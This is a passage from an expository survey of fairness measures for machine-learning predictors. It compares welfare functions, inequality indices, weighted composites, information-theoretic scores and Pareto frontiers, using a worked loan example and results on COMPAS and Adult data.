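Heidari and colleagues justify their measure with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. A person chooses between models from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing that they will be one of the people affected but not which one. Heidari and colleagues assume that this person is rational and dislikes risk, and so picks the model that gives a randomly chosen person the highest expected utility.

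Utility is the benefit raised to a power α between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of benefit adds less utility than the one before. With α = 0.5, utility is the square root of the benefit. Someone behind the veil would be certain to get 0.8 under A. Under D, they would have an 80% chance of getting at least 0.9 and a 20% chance of getting 0.78, only slightly less than under A.

Rawls himself favored a more cautious rule, *maximin*, which ranks options by the position of the worst-off person. Maximin ranks A above D, since 0.8 is more than 0.78. The paper's family of measures approaches maximin as α goes to minus infinity, but in this example it ranks A above D only when α is below about −64. Choosing A means giving up large gains for four people to spare the fifth a loss of 0.02.

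### What a welfare function must satisfy

A *social welfare function* gives each distribution of benefits a single value, so it can rank any two distributions. Heidari and colleagues start from axioms that economists commonly impose on such functions:

- *Monotonicity*: if everyone is better off, welfare is higher.
- *Symmetry*: only the benefit levels matter, and who receives them does not.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: people whose benefit is the same under two options do not affect how the options rank.
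- *Independence of common scale*: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

A continuous function that satisfies the first three axioms must be a sum in which each person contributes an amount that depends only on their own benefit. Adding the fourth axiom narrows these functions to a family with one parameter, α. For α above zero, welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits, each raised to the power α. For α = 0, it is the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, and for α below zero, it is minus the sum of the powers. When α is less than 1, the function satisfies the transfer principle, so moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare.

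Inequality indices satisfy the transfer principle and symmetry, and the generalized entropy index also satisfies the condition on scale. They do not satisfy monotonicity or independence of unconcerned agents. Suppose two of three people would each get 1 under a strict policy and 2 under a generous one, while the third gets the same amount under both. If the third person gets 1, the strict policy scores better on inequality because it makes all three equal. If the third person gets 2, the generous policy scores better for the same reason. Welfare is higher under the generous policy in both cases.

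An egalitarian can reply that accepting the independence axiom assumes the point in dispute. If fairness concerns how people stand relative to one another, the third person's position matters even though the choice does not change it. The axioms show exactly where the two views disagree, but not which one is right.

Welfare functions lack zero-normalization, so no particular value means that a predictor is perfectly fair. An auditor can use them to compare predictors but not to certify a single predictor as fair.

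The value of α also needs care. At α = 1, welfare is a plain sum, and *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that the sum ignores distribution, since it is the same whether half the population has 1 and half has 0, or everyone has 0.5. Using logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the benefits together, so a single benefit of zero makes the whole product zero. With the benefits that Speicher and colleagues use, everyone whom the bank wrongly refuses has a benefit of zero, so any two predictors that each wrongly refuse at least one applicant would tie. Values of α between 0 and 1 avoid both problems.

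### When welfare and inequality agree

The *Atkinson index* connects the two approaches. It uses the benefit level that, if everyone had it, would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution. For D with α = 0.5, this level is 0.992, the square of 0.996. The index is the percentage by which this level falls below the average benefit, which is 0.8 percent for D and 2.3 percent for B.

Rearranging the definition gives

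equivalent equal benefit = average benefit × (1 − Atkinson index).

Ranking by the left-hand side is the same as ranking by welfare. D has higher welfare than A because its average benefit is 25 percent higher and its inequality takes away less than 1 percent. The equation also explains why, as Heidari and colleagues prove, if two distributions have the same average benefit, the one with the lower Atkinson index always has the higher welfare.

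They also prove that generalized entropy with α between 0 and 1 ranks distributions in the same order as the corresponding Atkinson index. Speicher and colleagues used α = 2 in their experiments, which is outside that range. When two predictors have the same average benefit, their index can therefore disagree with this kind of welfare about which is better. This cannot happen for yes-or-no predictions with benefits of 0, 1 and 2, because both measures then rank the predictor with fewer errors as better.

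Heidari and colleagues compared the measures on five models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data: logistic regression, a neural network, AdaBoost, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier. They assigned a benefit of 0 to defendants wrongly labeled likely to reoffend, 1 to those labeled correctly and 1.5 to those wrongly labeled low risk. Welfare (with α = 0.8) and the Atkinson index ranked the five models identically. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar average benefits (0.96 or 0.97 for three of them and 0.89 for the other two). The experiment therefore gives no reason to choose one measure over the other, since their rankings can differ only when the models' average benefits differ.

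### Tighter constraints and worse outcomes

Economists often describe policy as the problem of a *social planner*, who distributes a limited resource to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that for any classifier produced by ordinary training for accuracy, there is a set of weights that would lead a planner to make the same decisions.

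The weights implied by a classifier's decisions can reveal a value judgment that is not apparent from how it was trained. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018) infers these weights for loan decisions, setting the planner's budget to the number of applicants the classifier accepts. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but a loan would raise the poorer one's utility four times as much. A planner indifferent between them would have to give the richer applicant's utility four times the weight. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) also infers weights from decisions, but uses them to study power, asking whose welfare an organization's actual decisions imply that it values.

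Every classifier has some weights that would justify it, so the weights alone do not rank classifiers. With yes-or-no decisions, many sets of weights also fit the same list of accepted applicants. Someone still has to argue that one set of weights is more just than another.

Hu and Chen's main results describe how tightening a fairness constraint affects the people being classified. They study a support vector machine that separates accepted from refused people with a flat boundary. Training minimizes the loss, a measure of error, while limiting the association between people's group and their position relative to the boundary (which side they are on and how far from it). A lower limit counts as fairer. Each group's welfare is the share of its members whom the classifier accepts.

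As the limit falls, the boundary moves gradually, but individual decisions change only when someone crosses it. Two kinds of step matter for the argument:

1. Between crossings, the loss rises while every decision stays the same. The designer is worse off and neither group gains.
2. At some crossings, a person goes from accepted to refused and nobody moves the other way. The designer and that person's group are both worse off, and the other group is no better off.

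Always preferring the classifier with the tighter limit therefore violates the *Pareto principle*, the rule that a planner should not choose one option when everyone prefers another.

To test this on real data, Hu and Chen trained classifiers on the Adult income data, with men and women as the groups. They varied the limit from zero to about 0.175, above which it no longer affected the classifier. The groups' acceptance rates moved up and down as the limit changed, and at some settings a tighter limit left both groups and the designer worse off.

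The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common or how large they are. The limit is also a stand-in for the gap in acceptance rates, used here because it is easier to optimize. If a woman loses her acceptance when women already have the lower rate, the gap widens even though the limit is tighter. Some of these steps are therefore also unfair by demographic parity, partly because of the stand-in. The loan example does not have this problem, because refusing 18 more orange applicants removes the whole gap in acceptance rates.

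Preferring the fairer classifier fails as a general rule, but a weaker version is defensible. A designer can first discard every predictor that another one Pareto-dominates and then compare the rest by fairness. The first step prevents the worst cases of levelling down but leaves most choices open. It does not rule out either A or D, for example, because each is better for someone.

Some ways of closing a gap between two groups make both worse off, while others help the group with the lower rate. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which income raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing the role of income narrows the gap and lowers both rates. If being married instead raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing the role of marital status narrows the gap and raises women's rate. A metric that measures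 only the gap would not show whether women's rate rose or fell.

### Why accepting everyone wins

The welfare measure has a weakness of its own. With the benefits of 0, 1 and 2 and square-root utility, average welfare is

W = 1 − m + 0.41f,

where m and f are again the shares of false negatives and false positives. Every mistaken acceptance raises welfare, so the best policy is to accept everyone. Heidari and colleagues state this result themselves, and it holds even when a perfect predictor is available.

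The table applies the formula to the loan example and also shows the bank's profit, assuming it earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default.

| Policy | Average benefit | Inequality index (α = 2) | Average welfare | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.88 | 0.223 | 0.810 | 12 |
| Model A | 0.88 | 0.223 | 0.810 | 12 |
| Model B | 0.96 | 0.173 | 0.878 | 14 |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 60 |
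| Accept everyone | 1.40 | 0.061 | 1.166 | −20 |

The inequality index ranks the perfect predictor first, while welfare ranks it below lending to everyone. This is because the welfare calculation includes only the applicants and leaves out the bank's losses. In a bail case, it would leave out the victims of crimes committed by released defendants. Even for the applicants, benefit differs from well-being. A borrower who defaults has the highest possible benefit but may lose their home.

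Heidari and colleagues recommend training a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a chosen floor, rather than maximizing welfare alone. The accuracy objective limits how readily the model makes favorable predictions. On the COMPAS data, raising the floor reduced inequality and narrowed the gaps in error rates between black and white defendants. Those gaps reached zero when nearly everyone got the favorable label.

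A welfare floor can also leave group differences unchanged. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted crime levels in 1,994 US communities, with scores reversed so that higher was better. The model met high floors mainly by adding a constant to every prediction, which does not change the gap between groups. They prove that when a linear model can fit the data perfectly, adding a constant is the optimal way to meet any floor above 1. For example, with α = 0.5 and a floor of 1.1, the model adds 0.21 to everyone's score.

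### Adding budgets and other people's interests

*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) studies the case where the number of places is fixed, so not everyone can be accepted. Its parameter β represents aversion to inequality and is the same as the parameter of the Atkinson index (one minus Heidari's α). Each person has a starting utility, and being selected adds some amount to it. The planner maximizes welfare by selecting the people whose selection would add the most to the total.

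Suppose one applicant has a starting utility of 1 and would gain 0.5 if selected, while a disadvantaged applicant has 0.5 and would gain 0.4. With β = 0, only the size of the gain matters, so the planner selects the better-off applicant. With β = 1, welfare is the sum of log utilities, so proportional gains matter. The planner then selects the disadvantaged applicant, whose utility would rise by 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for the better-off applicant.

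Chen and colleagues use this model to ask when maximizing welfare would produce the group criteria. In one scenario, disadvantaged people gain somewhat less from selection, and there are places for 60 percent of the population. Maximizing welfare then produces demographic parity at β = 0.833, and above that value the planner selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as a mortgage harms a borrower who is later evicted. If the planner must select 80 percent of the population, no value of β produces demographic parity, because parity would require selecting people whom selection harms.

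The model is less informative about equalized odds and predictive parity because it assumes that, within each group, the planner selects every qualified person before any unqualified one. Real predictors make mistakes about who is qualified, and the two criteria conflict because of those mistakes.

When the number of places is not fixed, the evaluation can include the decision-maker's interests directly. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) assign separate utilities to the decision-maker and the people affected, then measure fairness from the average utility of each group of affected people. The fairness score can be the gap between the groups, the worse-off group's average, or a sum that gives disadvantaged groups more weight. In the loan example, the lower of the two groups' average benefits is 0.80 for the current model, 0.83 for model A and 0.90 for model B. This score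 distinguishes the current model from model A, which the welfare column above cannot do because its symmetry means it ignores group membership.

Wilms and Heitz find that the decision rules with the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's utility and fairness always apply a separate cutoff for each group to people's chances of success. For some utilities, the rule accepts people below the cutoff and refuses those above it. A bank following such a rule would lend to the applicants in one group who were least likely to repay. Few people would call that fair to the applicants the bank refused, even if it brought the groups' average utilities closer together.

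In other recent work, a planner makes the final judgment. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) models fairness as a regulator's evaluation of how decisions distribute utility across groups. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), a planner sets weights that can favor people on low incomes or guarantee everyone a minimum. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025) extend the approach beyond yes-or-no decisions in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*. They design algorithms that sort people or data points into clusters while maximizing either the total utility of the groups or the utility of the worst-off group.

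Many training methods minimize losses, and converting losses into utilities is not straightforward. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that the welfare axioms lead to a separate measure of harm, "malfare", and that minimizing it is not the same as treating a loss as negative utility.

### Egalitarian replies

Hu and Chen grant that a sum of utilities does not capture every reason to limit inequality, and that the Pareto principle has faults. For instance, an unequal rule might mark one group as inferior even if it gives every group more loans. Someone who gives this harm enough weight can accept some levelling down. A welfare economist could instead count the harm in the utilities, but the benefit functions in this literature depend only on a person's predicted and recorded labels, so they leave it out.

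Levelling down is also easy to confuse with redistribution. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes it from losses that a limited budget makes unavoidable. If a university has 100 places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another, but the first group gains. The objection to levelling down is strongest where a decision-maker could help one group without harming another, as when a hospital can improve its screening for the group it serves badly.

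Egalitarians can also combine equality with a minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", in which each group's rate must reach a floor. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that replacing utility with another quantity is not enough. If a rule requires the same share of each group to be above a poverty line, a designer can satisfy it by pushing people below the line in every group. Requiring both equality and a minimum limits how many people can be pushed below it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a designer could instead maximize the utility of the marginalized group, which gives no credit for harming anyone else.

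Kasy and Abebe argue that inequality matters but think that fairness metrics measure it in the wrong place. They would look beyond an algorithm's own decisions and estimate how it changes inequality or welfare across the whole population. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired only to maximize profit would satisfy predictive parity, however unequal the resulting incomes were. Treating people equally within a program can also leave their incomes further apart than treating them unequally would. Suppose that two people have incomes of 10 and 30, and a program has 10 to give away. Splitting the money equally leaves them with 15 and 35, while giving it all to the poorer person leaves them with 20 and 30.

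## Scoring several fairness criteria at once: weights, common scales and frontiers

Inequality and welfare indices replace the group criteria with a single quantity. Another approach keeps the criteria and scores each predictor on each one separately. The table shows these scores for the three models in the loan example. A smaller gap is fairer.

| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
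| Gap in acceptance rates (demographic parity) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Larger of the gaps in FPR and FNR (equalized odds) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gap in PPV (predictive parity) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% | 68% |

Model A does best on two criteria and model B on the third. To rank the models, the bank can combine each model's scores into one number or compare the models score by score.

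### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each gap by a weight and add the results. Suppose predictor 1 has a gap of 0.02 in demographic parity and 0.10 in equalized odds, while predictor 2 has gaps of 0.10 and 0.04. With a weight of w on demographic parity and 1 − w on equalized odds, the totals are

predictor 1: 0.02w + 0.10(1 − w) = 0.10 − 0.08w,

predictor 2: 0.10w + 0.04(1 − w) = 0.04 + 0.06w.

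The totals are equal when w is 0.06/0.14, or about 0.43. Predictor 1 is fairer if demographic parity gets more weight than that, and predictor 2 is fairer if it gets less.

The effect of equal weights depends on the units. Equalized odds covers two error rates, so it has two gaps. If 0.10 and 0.04 are the averages of those gaps, an auditor who adds the gaps instead will get 0.20 and 0.08. The ranking then flips at a weight of 0.60, and equal weights favor predictor 2 instead of predictor 1.

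In the loan example, equal weights on the three gaps put model A first. If the bank puts more weight on predictive parity and splits the rest equally, model B overtakes model A once that weight reaches about two thirds.

Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. Suppose three predictors have gaps on two fairness criteria of (0, 0.10), (0.10, 0) and (0.06, 0.06). If the weights sum to 1, the third predictor always has a total of 0.06, and at least one of the other two has a total of 0.05 or less. Someone who wants both gaps to be moderate would choose the third predictor, but no set of weights selects it.

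Some composite scores have fixed weights and a pass mark. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) describes two from a standard by India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre: a Bias Index for each protected attribute and one Fairness Score for the whole system. According to *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026), the Bias Index is the square root of the average squared distance between each metric and its ideal value, and a system with an index of at most 0.1 counts as unbiased. Predictors 1 and 2 would both pass, with indexes of 0.072 and 0.076. A predictor with a gap of 0.30 on one metric and no gap on nine others would also pass, with an index of 0.095. A developer could therefore improve a bad score by adding metrics that the system already meets.

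Equal weights are common elsewhere too. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) weights both parts of an index of disagreement between metrics equally and leaves the effect of other weights to future work. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) instead combines criteria according to one person's values. It defines an overall value function for someone who cares about equal opportunity and two measures of accuracy, and applies that function to COMPAS.

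Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, leave the weights to the people with a stake in the decision. They define eight metrics by combining three choices:

- whether to compare group averages or matched pairs of people from different groups
- whether to treat existing differences in qualifications between groups as legitimate or as the result of systemic disadvantage
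- whether to include everyone or only people with a positive outcome

Each metric is a ratio between the disadvantaged group and the advantaged one, where 1 means parity. Training minimizes prediction error minus a weighted sum of the ratios.

Equal values can mean different things even when every metric is a ratio. If one matched pair has a ratio of 0.5 and another has a ratio of 1.5, the average is 1, which looks like parity although neither pair receives equal treatment. A ratio of 1 between group averages does not show whether matched pairs are treated equally. The training formula also rewards higher ratios without limit, so a model can improve its score by raising a ratio above 1.

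Rahman and colleagues tested the framework on data about income, reoffending, medical care and credit. They kept the total weight on fairness fixed and gradually shifted it between two metrics. Improving one metric usually worsened the other, as expected. In a few cases, including COMPAS, putting nearly all the weight on one metric made both worse. The weight on a criterion therefore does not reliably indicate how well the trained model will satisfy it.

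Rahman and colleagues also searched for the best model for each of three imagined stakeholders, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, the model for civil rights organizations reached a ratio of 0.95 on the metric assigned to them, while the model for public safety advocates reached 0.83 on a different metric. The researchers chose each stakeholder's metric from their reading of the literature rather than by asking members of these groups, so the example shows how to use weights but is not evidence of what they should be.

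### Mutual information as a common unit

Another way to make scores comparable is to express every criterion in the same unit. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. For a person's group A and some variable B, it is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For the bank's current model, the uncertainty about an applicant's decision is 0.999 bits if the group is unknown and 0.935 bits on average if it is known. The difference, 0.064 bits, measures the violation of demographic parity.

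*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) obtains different criteria by changing B. For demographic parity, B is the prediction. For equal opportunity, it is the prediction among people with a positive outcome, and for equal accuracy, it is whether the prediction is correct. The method handles any number of groups and labels. The score for equalized odds is still a weighted sum of the value for people with positive outcomes and the value for people with negative outcomes.

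They added the score as a penalty during training and tested it on the Adult income data, with eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status, and on celebrity photographs. Stronger penalties lowered the chosen score in each experiment. In a task with three hair colors, the strongest penalty cut the demographic parity score by 96 percent and lowered accuracy by up to 9.1 percent. Training for equal accuracy barely improved demographic parity and made equal opportunity substantially worse.

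Before any penalty, the Adult model scored 0.0037 for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy. The paper concludes that the model is less biased in accuracy than in acceptance rates. However, it cautions in a footnote that raw values are generally not comparable across criteria, and suggests dividing each by the uncertainty about B.

For example, with two groups of equal size, acceptance rates of 45 and 55 percent give about 0.007 bits, and so do rates of 2.9 and 7.1 percent. After dividing by the uncertainty about the decision, the second pair scores more than three times as high as the first, but the difference between its rates is less than half as large. Whether the two cases are equally unfair depends on which of these comparisons matters, and choosing a unit does not settle that.

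Even two scores for the same criterion can rank predictors differently. Monnier and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that reduces the sum of the distances between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. At the strongest penalty in the comparison, their method had the lower mutual information (0.0045, against 0.0054) but the higher sum of distances (0.191, against 0.081). Both scores measure demographic parity, but the sum counts all 20 groups in the test equally, while mutual information gives larger groups more weight.

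### How the information scores overlap

A weighted sum of several scores may count the same unfairness more than once. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, study this overlap. They measure demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity in bits, with predictive parity covering refusals as well as acceptances. They then split the information that predictions and recorded outcomes carry about people's groups into four parts:

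| Part | What it contains | Criteria it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the prediction | Information about the group that is in the prediction but not in the outcome | Demographic parity, equalized odds |
| Redundant | Information that is in both | Demographic parity |
| Synergistic | Information that appears only when the two are combined | Equalized odds, predictive parity |
| Unique to the outcome | Information that is in the outcome but not in the prediction | Predictive parity |

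Their hiring examples isolate each part. If equal shares of two groups are qualified and an employer hires everyone from one group and nobody from the other, all the information is unique to the prediction. If the employer instead hires the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of the other, all the information is synergistic, because the hiring rates are equal and only the combination of qualification and decision reveals the group.

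Two other examples show that equal values under different criteria need not mean equal unfairness. In both, being qualified matches membership of the privileged group 90 percent of the time. A perfect predictor violates only demographic parity, by 0.53 bits. A predictor unrelated to group violates only predictive parity, also by 0.53 bits. The scores are equal because both come from the same difference in qualification between the groups, but an employer using the first predictor would hire exactly the qualified candidates, while one using the second could be hiring at random.

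The loan models have the following scores in bits.

| | Current model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| Equalized odds | 0.050 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Predictive parity, including refusals | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The current model now scores better than model B on predictive parity, although model B has equal PPVs. Among the applicants model B refuses, 50 percent of the orange ones and 33 percent of the blue ones would have repaid, a wider gap than under the current model.

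The scores also obey an identity. Let D be the mutual information between group and recorded outcome, which the predictor cannot change. It follows from the rules for mutual information that

demographic parity score + predictive parity score = D + equalized odds score.

If we add the equalized odds score to both sides, the sum of all three scores equals D plus twice the equalized odds score. An equally weighted sum therefore ranks predictors by equalized odds alone, even if someone chose equal weights to avoid favoring any criterion. In the loan example, D is 0.020, and the sums are about 0.12 for the current model, 0.02 for model A and 0.10 for model B.

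Hamman and Dutta trained neural networks on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and penalties for violating different combinations of criteria. D was 0.037 bits. Penalizing only violations of demographic parity left scores of 0.012 for demographic parity, 0.001 for equalized odds and 0.025 for predictive parity. Penalizing violations of all three criteria reduced the first two scores to zero and raised the third to 0.037. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has the same scores, and Hamman and Dutta do not report accuracy, so the result may have little practical value.

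### Sparsity as a common scale

Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, leave the criteria in place and change how to compare the groups. Most metrics for more than two groups report the largest gap between any two of them. The paper replaces that gap with a measure of *sparsity*, meaning how far a few large values dominate a list. The version used in its main experiments, a case of the *PQ Index*, is

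1 − (average of the group rates)/(root mean square of the group rates).

The PQ Index is zero when all the group rates are equal. It is closely related to the inequality index of Speicher and colleagues. If E is the generalized entropy index of the group rates at α = 2, with each group counted once, the PQ Index equals 1 − 1/√(1 + 2E). It therefore ranks predictors in the same order as the between-group part of Speicher and colleagues' index would if all the groups were the same size.

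The index depends only on proportions, so it gives 0.051 to acceptance rates of 60 and 30 percent, to acceptance rates of 2 and 1 percent, and to false positive rates of 40 and 20 percent. When there are two groups, equal scores therefore mean equal ratios between the groups' rates, whether those rates measure loans granted or mistakes made.

The paper's score for equalized odds can also miss violations, because it averages each group's true positive and false positive rates before comparing groups. Suppose a bank accepts 80 percent of good payers and 20 percent of future defaulters in one group, and 60 and 40 percent in the other. Both averages are 50 percent, so the score is zero, although each rate differs by 20 points between the groups.

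Sheng and colleagues compared the sparsity index with the largest gap on five classification and two regression data sets, using eight methods of reducing bias for classification and three for regression. The two measures gave mostly similar curves of fairness against performance, but they diverged when there were many groups. In simulated data, the researchers added groups with intermediate rates while holding the largest difference fixed. The largest gap in the unadjusted model's predictions stayed about the same, but the sparsity index fell.

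Sheng and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the largest gap can become extreme when one tiny group has unusual data. But it also means that bad treatment of one group can count for less when there are more groups. If two groups have acceptance rates of 50 and 10 percent, the index is 0.168. Adding eight groups with rates of 50 percent lowers it to 0.032, although the worst-off group is treated no better. Sheng and colleagues also warn that optimizing for sparsity could neglect small or marginalized groups.

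*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines a fairness measure as any function that gives an allocation of resources a number from 0 to 1, which lets a user combine several measures with weights. Its examples include the Gini index and *equity*, which requires that everyone receive at least what they need. Although the measures share a range, the same difference in score can mean different things under different measures. Equity takes only the values 0 and 1, so an allocation that leaves one family a dollar short scores the same as one that leaves every family with nothing.

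### Dominance and frontiers

Comparing lists entry by entry avoids weights. One predictor Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. In the first table, model B dominates the current model. Its gaps in acceptance rates and predictive value are smaller, the larger of its two error-rate gaps is the same, and it is more accurate. Neither model A nor model B dominates the other. This limited ranking still depends on how the metrics are defined, because model B no longer dominates the current model when predictive parity includes refusals.

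The predictors that no available alternative dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Researchers often plot it with accuracy on one axis and a fairness gap on the other. The frontier excludes predictors that nobody has reason to choose, but it cannot rank the ones that remain, since none of them dominates another. A predictor that accepts every loan applicant has no gap in acceptance or error rates, so it is on the frontier for accuracy and either gap unless a more accurate predictor also has no gap.

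Adding criteria leaves even more pairs unranked. If scores on different criteria were unrelated, one of two predictors would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, a quarter of the time with three and less than 1 percent of the time with eight. Real metrics are related, so these figures are only a guide, but adding a criterion can rank an unranked pair only if the two predictors were tied on all the existing criteria.

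Smola and Smola derive a frontier that applies to every predictor, not just to those someone has trained. They define unfairness as the gap in acceptance rates plus the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. A predictor's signal in a group is the difference between its true positive and false positive rates there. They prove that

unfairness ≥ gap in base rates × signal

in each group. The base rates in the loan example differ by 1/6, and model A has a signal of 0.3 in both groups, so its unfairness must be at least 0.05. That is exactly its gap in acceptance rates, so model A is on the frontier. The current model's unfairness is 0.60 and model B's is 0.57, both far above the minimum for their signals. But this definition of unfairness is itself an equally weighted sum, and it leaves out predictive parity, which is the criterion that model B meets.

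They tested the bound on income data, COMPAS and a California census sample. Existing methods that try to remove group information from the data before training mostly fell well short of the frontier. Separate cutoffs for each group, chosen partly at random, matched the frontier up to the largest signal possible with equal error rates. Beyond that point, extra signal came only from the group that was easier to predict.

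### Fairea's baseline

A method that reduces a fairness gap usually also reduces accuracy, so a researcher needs to know whether the gain in fairness justifies the loss in accuracy. Hort, Zhang and colleagues presented Fairea, a tool for judging this, at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021). As *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) explains, Fairea randomly alters a growing share of the original model's predictions, from 10 to 100 percent. The resulting accuracy and fairness scores form a baseline that any reasonable method should beat.

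In the loan example, a bank could pick half of the current model's decisions at random and replace them with acceptances. The acceptance rates would become 80 and 65 percent, halving the gap to 0.15, and accuracy would fall from 64 to 62 percent. A method that reaches the same gap with accuracy below 62 percent is worse than replacing decisions at random.

*Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes five possible verdicts on a method. It is "win-win" if it improves both accuracy and fairness, "lose-lose" if it worsens both, and "inverted" if it improves accuracy but worsens fairness. If it improves fairness but worsens accuracy, the trade-off is "good" if it beats the baseline and "bad" otherwise.

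The test is easy to pass in principle, and *ABCFair* (2024) describes the baseline as the worst possible trade-off. Yet *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) found that most existing methods had a poor trade-off by this standard. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that its own method, FairHOME, beat the baseline in 87.7 percent of cases across 24 tasks and 30 pairs of fairness and performance measures.

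Fairea compares each method with the original model, so two methods with "good" trade-offs at different points remain hard to compare. The 2022 study uses a finer score, the area between a method's result and the baseline. This score ranks methods, but it again fixes how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. Scoring a method by the percentage of cases it wins also involves weights, because every metric and data set counts equally.

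### Unprocessing

Predictors on a frontier are hard to compare partly because they have different levels of fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, bring them to the same level before comparing them. Their method builds on *postprocessing*, which keeps a model's scores and sets a separate cutoff for each group so that error rates are equal. *Unprocessing* does roughly the reverse, taking a model trained to be fair and choosing the group cutoffs that maximize its accuracy, without any fairness constraint.

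The method corrects two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared fairness methods that used different underlying models, so a better model could look like a better method. They had also compared postprocessing at exactly equal error rates with rivals that allowed some difference. Cruz and Hardt's procedure was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on each data set, covering 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.
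2. Unprocess all of them and select the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
3. Postprocess that single model to every level of equalized odds violation, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

They trained about 11,000 models across 11 scenarios, using six data sets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. The main tests used US census data and the four largest racial groups. In every case, the curve from the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within the margin of error.

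On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Fairness methods were useful in these cases because they produced more accurate scores, to which the researchers could then apply any level of constraint.

In the loan example, model A meets equalized odds with 64 percent accuracy, while model B has 68 percent accuracy but unequal error rates. The bank could equalize model B's error rates by also accepting a random three eighths of the blue applicants whom model B refuses. The adjusted model would accept 75 percent of the good payers and 50 percent of the future defaulters in each group. Its accuracy would be 65 percent, slightly better than model A's at the same level of fairness.

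That ranking depends on counting both kinds of error equally. If a default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier profit figures, the adjusted model B would make a profit of 5, compared with 12 for model A. The adjustment also removes the predictive parity that distinguished model B, since its PPVs become 0.75 and 0.60. Unprocessing can show which model is the better starting point for equalized odds, but not whether equalized odds or predictive parity is the better goal. Cruz and Hardt make no claim about whether error rates should be equal.

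Their result has practical limits too. Postprocessing requires the decision-maker to know each person's group and apply different cutoffs to different groups, and exact equality may require random decisions. The experiments covered data in tables, not images or text. They also left out COMPAS, partly because earlier researchers had found that its inputs can leak the outcome. Such leakage may explain why Rahman and colleagues report 96.6 percent accuracy on COMPAS, while Speicher and colleagues' models reached only 65 to 67 percent.

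### The Pokémon Theorem

Weighted sums and frontiers both start from a chosen list of criteria, so Smola and Smola's "Pokémon Theorem", which states that no finite list of criteria is enough to establish that a predictor is fair, applies to both.

The proof is geometric. Many criteria compare a function's average across two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the predictor accepts and 0 for everyone else. Smola and Smola represent the entire statistical difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and it holds when the arrow is at right angles to that direction. Because m criteria cover at most m dimensions, the arrow can be at right angles to all of their directions and still have some length. The criterion that points along the arrow then fails.

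As a simpler case, suppose one group has equal numbers of people with low, middle and high incomes, coded 0, 1 and 2, while the other has half low and half high. Both groups have an average of 1, so they pass a check on average income, but they fail a check on the share with middle incomes. Two well-chosen checks are enough to prove that the groups have the same income distribution when there are only three possible values, but no finite number is enough when there are infinitely many.

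The theorem limits what a composite score can mean. If a score uses only the gaps on a checklist of fairness criteria, it reaches its best value when all those gaps are zero, even if the groups differ in other ways. Choosing better weights cannot fix this, because weights only change how much each gap counts.

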